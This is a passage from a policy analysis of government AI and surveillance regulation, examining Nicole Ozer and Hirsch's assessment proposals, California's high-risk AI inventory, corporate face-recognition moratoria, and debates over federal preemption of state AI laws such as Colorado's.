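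The ACLU's California affiliates had also applied the approach to AI in May 2024, in a comment on Governor Gavin Newsom's order on generative AI. As summarised in the ACLU of Northern California's *How Policymakers Can Make Sure AI Protects Civil Rights*, the comment proposed an evidence-based evaluation of "whether the risks outweigh the benefits". The 2026 standard is stricter because it would stop an agency if risks and benefits were about equal, when the 2024 wording would seem to let it proceed. The lists of prohibited uses are similar, but the 2024 list covered any criminal justice system that incorporates AI, so it didn't depend on what counts as control.

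It is hard to tell whether the ordinances have changed many decisions. The guide describes three California cases in which officials backed down. San Jose police grounded a drone after protests, Oakland's council voted against expanding the port's surveillance system citywide, and Santa Clara County cancelled the purchase of a phone-tracking device in 2015 because the manufacturer would not agree to basic transparency.

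These changes are real, but advocates selected the cases, and all three places acted before they had an ordinance based on the model. The cases are evidence that publicity and questions from elected officials can stop a purchase, but much weaker evidence that a law requiring those questions would have the same effect, since a council may approve whatever the police submit. A better test would compare how often councils reject or amend police requests in cities with an ordinance and in similar cities without one.

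### California's inventory

An agency can skip these steps if it can decide that they don't apply to its system. A 2023 California law requires a yearly inventory of "high-risk" automated decision systems in state government. The first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), listed none. Ozer and Hirsch cite this result as a sign of gaps in how officials interpret "high risk".

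The next edition, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six such systems. They include tools that predict whether prisoners will reoffend, check unemployment claims for fraud, and detect AI-written student work, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Some were already in use when the state reported none. The department said it found more because it had questioned agencies more closely, according to HSJ Chronicle's *California Acknowledges Using High-Risk AI Tools*. It considered another six tools but decided they did not meet the definition.

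The increase from none to six shows that self-reporting works badly unless someone checks the answers. Ozer and Hirsch's inventory would list all AI systems, which would remove the argument over "high risk", but agencies could still argue about what counts as AI. The judge in *Cahoo* called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and an agency that wanted to avoid an assessment could describe its own system the same way. A rule that covered all automated decision systems, however simple, would be harder to avoid.

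California's other rules have a similar gap. In December 2024, the state published guidelines on how generative AI might affect vulnerable communities. Ozer and Hirsch praise them as a model of consultation but acknowledge that they leave out other kinds of AI and that many of the provisions are only recommendations. CalMatters (2024) reported that the state's new purchasing rules for generative AI would not have prevented an earlier case in which an algorithm flagged 600,000 Californians' unemployment claims as potentially fraudulent.

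### The cost of waiting

Supporters of faster adoption can point out that people also suffer when government works badly without AI. In March 2026, for example, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) announced plans for an AI tool to help Californians find programmes and benefits. If such a tool works, some families miss out on money they are entitled to during every month of consultation. These families are hard to identify, so they are less likely to attend a public meeting than people who fear the system.

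In *Making AI Work for the Public*, a New America report, Kleiman, Gordon and Garcia (2025) argue for judging public AI by its results. They classified 77% of state AI bills proposed or passed since 2019 as "controlling", meaning the bills restrict AI or set guardrails. They want more laws that enable agencies to adapt their services. One state administrator told them that most legislators had some idea of the harms to punish but little sense of what the state should move towards.

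Like Ozer, the three authors want government to listen to residents, and they warn that using AI only for efficiency will produce a "faster bureaucracy". They disagree with her mainly about timing. They would let agencies experiment under limited risk and learn from the results, while Ozer and Hirsch want the evidence before the agency commits.

The delay seems minor for large systems. Michigan chose a contractor to replace MiDAS in November 2022 and launched the new system four years later, so six months of consultation would have added relatively little. The objection is stronger for small tools. Kleiman and colleagues found that most state pilots involved tasks such as drafting memos, translating text and summarising handbooks. Ozer and Hirsch list translation among the promising uses of AI, but a translation tool for benefit forms could affect people's access to services, so it would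 have to go through all four steps. They set no deadline for a decision and describe no shorter process for tools that are cheap to test and easy to switch off. Adding a shorter process would answer much of the objection.

A fair assessment would also need to measure how well people do the job now. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had ended automatic fraud decisions, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency decisions that came before them. People are more likely to appeal bad decisions than good ones, so this is not the agency's overall error rate. It does suggest that people who decide cases in place of a flawed system may also do it badly. The required section on alternatives could include this comparison, but Ozer and Hirsch do not explicitly ask for it.

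### Procedure again

Ozer criticises privacy law for relying on procedural safeguards, yet this process is itself mostly procedural. According to a commentary in CalMatters (2026), the state inventory shows that regulating technology through transparency will fail even to let the public know what the government is doing. If so, an agency could hold the meetings, publish the assessment and still do what it had always intended.

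Ozer and Hirsch can reply that their process, unlike a privacy notice, stops a project if the agency can't prove its case. That reply depends on who applies the standard, and under the memo, the agency that wants the system does so. A court could easily check whether an agency had published an assessment, but would have more trouble deciding whether benefits "substantially" outweighed harms. An independent reviewer with the power to reject a project would make the process much stronger.

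The standard is also looser than the "compelling public need" that California voters heard about in 1972. Suppose a fraud system would save a state $50 million a year and wrongly accuse 200 people. An agency could decide that the savings substantially outweigh the harm. Under the 1972 test, the savings alone would not normally justify using the system. Ozer may have accepted a weaker test because governors can adopt it quickly. The weaker test could still do a lot of good in states with no comparable right, but the memo is less rights-based than the rest of her work.

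### When voters choose more surveillance

If the public decides, as Ozer wants, it may reject the limits she supports. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance required police to get approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, before adopting new surveillance technology. In March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E with about 54% of the vote. It lets police use a new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it to the board.

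The vote for Proposition E complicates the argument in *Seeing Through Surveillance* that residents prefer other solutions. The guide cites a 2022 poll in which only 34% of San Francisco voters supported an expanded camera programme, while about 90% wanted better lighting and more drug and mental health services. The vote and the poll are compatible, since people can want both streetlights and cameras. Proposition E also loosened the rules on car chases and reduced police paperwork, so some people may have voted for it without caring much about surveillance. Still, voters gave up the requirement for prior approval when they could have kept it.

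Ozer appears to think that the public should choose only within limits set by rights. The ACLU of Northern California guide says that the community must lead any decision about surveillance technology, but it talks about empowering people to "limit or reject" surveillance, not to expand it. The uses prohibited in the 2026 memo would stay prohibited however people voted. EFF, which Ozer now leads, has joined the ACLU of Northern California in suing San Jose over nearly 500 licence plate cameras, according to Briefly's *San Jose's vast surveillance network is watching you. Be afraid*. The groups argue that the city's programme violates the state constitution because police search the data without a warrant.

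This position is consistent, and any country with a constitution limits majorities in a similar way. In California it also has a democratic basis, because voters adopted the right to privacy themselves and a city cannot repeal it. The full list of prohibited uses is harder to defend this way, because advocates wrote it and no court has held that the constitution forbids everything on it.

Ozer and Hirsch tell agencies to give extra weight to the people most affected, but their memo gives no way to choose between those people when they disagree. In a neighbourhood with many shootings, the people most affected include residents whom the police are likely to stop by mistake and residents who are afraid to walk home, and they will disagree about whether they want the cameras.

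## Who should set the rules: companies, Congress or the states

Private companies build most of the systems that agencies buy, and many use similar software themselves to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Ozer rejects self-regulation, which relies on companies' own principles and voluntary commitments. She wants binding laws, and she opposes any federal law that would stop the states from passing stronger ones.

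### The companies' arguments and their lobbying

In the Harvard paper, Ozer describes five arguments that she says industry has relied on since the 1970s. Companies claim that what is good for them is good for the world, so a cost to the company is a cost to everyone. They call their critics Luddites. They say the technology is inevitable, and that it is too complicated for ordinary people or politicians to understand. If none of this works, they say technology is a neutral tool and its makers are not responsible for what customers do with it.

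Ozer points out that the neutral-tool argument contradicts the claim that technology companies make the world better. She gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who defended Amazon's sales of face recognition to police when he was its chief executive. He accepted that people might put the company's products to "bad uses" but expected society to develop an "immune response".

An argument can be right even if lobbyists keep repeating it. Legislators do sometimes misunderstand technology, and a badly drafted rule can forbid something useful. Ozer's better point is that lobbyists say a bill will "stifle innovation" whatever the bill is about. If so, the claim cannot help a legislator tell a good bill from a bad one.

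Her lobbying figures come from the American Federation of Teachers article. The technology industry spent over $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, and Meta alone had roughly 90 lobbyists, one for every six members of Congress. Lobbying firms earned $92 million from AI-related work in the same period, though this figure does not show which side their clients were on. These sums indicate how much effort went into lobbying more than how well it worked. In those same nine months, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a bar on state laws, which Ozer calls the "holy grail" for technology companies.

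Ozer also cites a poll in which 82% of US voters said they did not trust technology leaders to regulate AI. Her memo with Hirsch dates the poll to 2025, but the magazine article correctly gives 2023. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), YouGov questioned 1,001 people that July for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. In an April 2025 poll, 69% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

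These polls support her case against self-regulation, but they do not show that people want the states in charge. In the 2023 poll, 56% supported federal agency regulation of AI and 14% opposed it.

### The 2020 halts on sales to police

Amazon, IBM and Microsoft all limited their face recognition business within days of one another in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Ozer credits the campaign her coalition had run since 2018. The campaign had made the product controversial, but it was probably not enough on its own, since Amazon held out for two years and gave way during the protests.

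IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition and opposed using any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that three years later the company signed a $69.8 million contract with the British Home Office. The later stages of the project would let immigration officials and police compare a photo with a database. IBM had said in 2020 that such one-to-many matching was the most likely to enable mass surveillance. The company denied breaking its promise because the system could not take in video and so could not scan a crowd, a defence that the phrase "general purpose" had left room for.

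Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. In an ACLU (2020) statement issued the same day, Ozer said the threat to civil rights "will not disappear in a year". She asked Amazon to extend the halt until the dangers "can be fully addressed" and to press Congress and state legislatures to do the same. Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely in May 2021, when the ACLU (2021) said the threats were "identical" to those of the year before.

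The moratorium still appears in the May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, but it covers only the use of face comparison by "police departments" in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing persons. The same terms require "law enforcement agencies", a wider category, to have a trained person examine the evidence independently before they act on a match, and to tell the public how they use the software. They may not use it for sustained surveillance of one person without a warrant or similar review, except in an emergency.

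The conditions suggest that Amazon expects some law enforcement agencies to remain customers. Computer Weekly reported that a Justice Department inventory that came to light in January 2024 listed the FBI as a user of Rekognition. A former employee has also accused Amazon of selling the software to British police, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Amazon says it has kept its promise.

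Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights", as The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020) reported. In July 2025 the rules for Microsoft's cloud service still prohibited use "by or for U.S. police departments" but did not mention federal agencies. The ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* had raised the issue of federal agencies in 2020, when neither Microsoft nor Amazon would confirm that its halt applied to the FBI or ICE.

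The halts are fairly good evidence that companies can act quickly. Microsoft had been calling for a federal law since 2018, and the three companies changed their policies in days while Congress was still debating. Companies also know their own products well and can change a policy without waiting for a legislature. Amazon's moratorium has already lasted longer than California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras.

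But Amazon could end the moratorium at any time by editing its terms, and no voter or person targeted by police could stop it. A company's promise also doesn't restrict its competitors. The Miami detectives who searched for Capitol rioters in January 2021 used Clearview. Smith warned in Fortune (2020) that responsible companies might cede the market to firms without such scruples. This is a strong argument for a law that binds every seller.

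The ACLU's Matt Cagle wanted legislators to draw that conclusion, saying in a statement (ACLU, 2020) that they could no longer deny the danger when "even the makers" refused to sell. He also accused Microsoft of promoting state bills that would "legitimize and expand" police use. Microsoft therefore wanted regulation, but of a kind the ACLU thought worse than none. Ozer's claim that business opposes "any substantive regulation" is too broad if it includes Microsoft, but her narrower claim that companies steer states towards weak laws fits this case.

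### A floor or a ceiling

If companies cannot set the rules, Congress or the states must. Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, which can include barring states from passing new laws on a subject. In her magazine article, Ozer says that any federal AI or privacy law must be "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that it must set a minimum that states may exceed.

California's Delete Act shows the difference. It lets residents use one state website to make data brokers delete their personal information and stop selling it. Suppose Congress passed a privacy law that required people to write to each broker separately. Californians would keep their website if the federal law were a floor, but they would lose it if the law were a ceiling. California could then bring it back only if Congress changed the law.

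Ozer wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, mainly because technology changes faster than Congress updates the law. If federal law barred stronger state protections, weak rules would stay in place. Her best evidence is the federal law on electronic communications, which Congress has not meaningfully updated since 1986. That law left states free to adopt stronger protections, so California could require warrants for email and location records in 2015.

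States can pass weak laws too, and Ozer says that lobbyists help them do so, then return to Washington to complain about a "patchwork". A federal floor would still leave people in those states with weak protection, but it would not reduce protection in other states to the same level.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing virtually any law aimed at AI. Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that it would have put nothing in place of those laws. The moratorium might well have blocked the city bans on face recognition. Its supporters cut it to five years, exempted laws that do not single out AI and tied it to federal broadband money. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans tried again in November through the annual defence bill, but the year ended without a national AI law.

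On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a national framework. Such an order cannot displace state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress. In March 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation. According to Ozer, members of Congress have introduced several bills that would broadly preempt state law. California's privacy agency opposed one proposal, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026.

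Ozer writes in the American Federation of Teachers article that technology companies are also privately lobbying for a weak federal privacy law that could override existing state ones. The effect of any federal law would depend heavily on its scope, because one that displaced only state safety rules for the most advanced models would leave most of the protections she writes about in place.

Even the December order would have Congress leave some subjects to the states, including their own use of AI. The four-step process in Ozer and Hirsch's memo governs state agencies, so it would probably survive such a law. State rules for private employers, landlords and insurers would be at much greater risk.

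### The case for one national standard

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who both testified to the House Judiciary Committee in September 2025, argue for national rules in an article published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They contrast AI with pork, citing the Supreme Court's 2023 decision to uphold a California law that set conditions for raising pigs whose meat is sold in the state. In their reading, it mattered that a farmer could raise some pigs for California and the rest for everyone else. They argue that a developer cannot do this with an AI model because even the richest companies could not afford to train a model to two different standards.

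If they are right, the strictest large state would set the rules for the whole country. Frazier and Thierer object to legislators in Albany and Sacramento "dictating national standards" to companies elsewhere. This objection is awkward for Ozer because she wants the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, and Texans cannot vote for the California legislators whose rules would affect them.

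The argument works best against state laws that dictate how developers train models, and is much weaker against laws about how people use them. For example, an employer in Denver can send a rejected applicant an explanation without anyone retraining the model. Companies can also change what a finished model does in a particular place by adding filters or instructions.

Frazier and Thierer also point to the number of state AI laws. Legislators proposed over 1,200 in 2025 and passed more than 180. But two laws conflict only if nobody can obey both, and a company can often meet two different standards by following the stricter one. Frazier and Thierer's own leading example is the recent California and New York laws on advanced AI, which they describe as similar. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, says the state laws in force in late 2025 placed no significant burden on developers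 or users of AI.

The cost to small firms is a more serious problem. Suppose 20 states have their own rules, and each state's rules cost a company $50,000 in legal work. The total of $1 million would be 20% of revenue for a company with $5 million in sales, but 0.001% for one with $100 billion. Large companies might benefit if the rules kept smaller competitors out. States could exempt small firms, but those firms' software can reject good applicants just as unfairly.

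Courts can already strike down a state law that interferes too much with trade between states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Supreme Court did this in 1981 to an Iowa law that kept 65-foot trucks off the state's roads. This remedy weakens the case for sweeping preemption, though few small firms could afford to bring such a lawsuit.

Frazier and Thierer would still let states enforce civil rights and consumer protection laws, which mostly apply after someone has shown harm. They want Congress to limit states' ability to require audits and impact assessments before a system goes into use. They disagree most with Ozer on this point, because she wants whoever deploys a risky system to justify it first. Acting only after harm can be too late, as it was in Michigan, where the state had already seized people's tax refunds when it began correcting its unemployment system's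 false accusations.

### Narrow preemption, one subject at a time

Bullock thinks Congress should displace state law only in narrow categories that it understands, and usually only once it has a federal policy to replace that law. He cites airline deregulation in 1978, when Congress stopped states from regulating "rates, routes, or services" but left them in charge of matters such as airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage.

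Electricity regulation took longer to settle. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s, when a generator could serve customers only a few miles away, so cities regulated it. States started taking over in 1907. Congress began regulating sales between states in 1935, after better technology had created a long-distance market and courts had struck down state attempts to govern it. Nobody could have sensibly divided these powers in the 1880s, and Bullock thinks nobody can do so for AI now.

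Bullock treats a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball as a useful starting point but does not endorse the trade it makes. Under the proposal, Congress would require AI developers to be more open and, in exchange, would bar state laws for three years in four areas, including algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination and mental health. Bullock would define the mental health area more tightly and suggests that two years might be better than three.

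An expiry date would address much of Ozer's worry about freezing the law, and her article does not explain why a short, narrow bar on state laws would be unacceptable. She could reply that companies would lobby to renew it, and that two years is a long time for someone kept out of work by a biased system, especially if the federal law required only transparency from developers. Those are good reasons to reject Ball's particular list, but not to oppose every form of preemption.

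### Colorado's two laws

Ozer and Hirsch include Colorado, the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, among their examples of state action. The law never took effect, though their Federation of American Scientists memo, dated 11 June 2026, says it did on 1 February 2026.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, with a start date in February 2026. The state later postponed it to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced the act, so the original would not take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The memo was already out of date when it appeared four weeks later.

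Elon Musk's company xAI had also gone to court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reported that the case was still pending and warned that it could delay the replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The repeal ended the original act, though the lawsuit may have influenced the legislature.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to actively prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law relies on notices, record-keeping and human review, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains. For example, if a tool materially influences a decision to reject an applicant, the employer must describe the tool's role within 30 days, according to CFO Dive.

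This looks like the 1970s retreat to procedural safeguards that Ozer describes, and it happened without any federal limit on state law. The contrast is imperfect because the first act also relied on procedures such as impact assessments. An explanation and a human review are also more useful to a rejected applicant than an "I agree" button.

Supporters of preemption can say that companies spent two years preparing for a Colorado law that never took effect. Bullock notes that the act also increased support for federal preemption before it had taken effect. Ozer's side can answer that the state changed its own law without help from Congress. Neither side learned much about the law's costs or benefits, since no company ever had to comply with the original version.

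The replacement should provide better evidence starting in 2027. Researchers could record how much companies of different sizes spend to comply with it, and how much of that work repeats what they already do for other states. If most of the cost comes from small differences between states' forms and definitions, Congress could remove that cost with a single standard as strict as Colorado's. If most of it comes from the strictness of the rules, a uniform standard would save money mainly by weakening them.

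Measuring the harm prevented would be harder. Researchers could test for it by sending employers matched job applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's race, in Colorado and in similar states, before and after the law takes effect. A larger fall in discrimination in Colorado than in the other states would be good evidence for letting states exceed a federal minimum. Researchers could also check how often human reviewers overturn a decision and whether they are right to do so.

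If the law made no difference, that would strengthen the case for sparing companies the expense. That finding would not count much against Ozer, because she already expects notice-based laws to fail. To test the bans she prefers, researchers would have to compare a state that forbids a particular use of AI with states that allow it. They could not do this if Congress had barred states from passing such bans.
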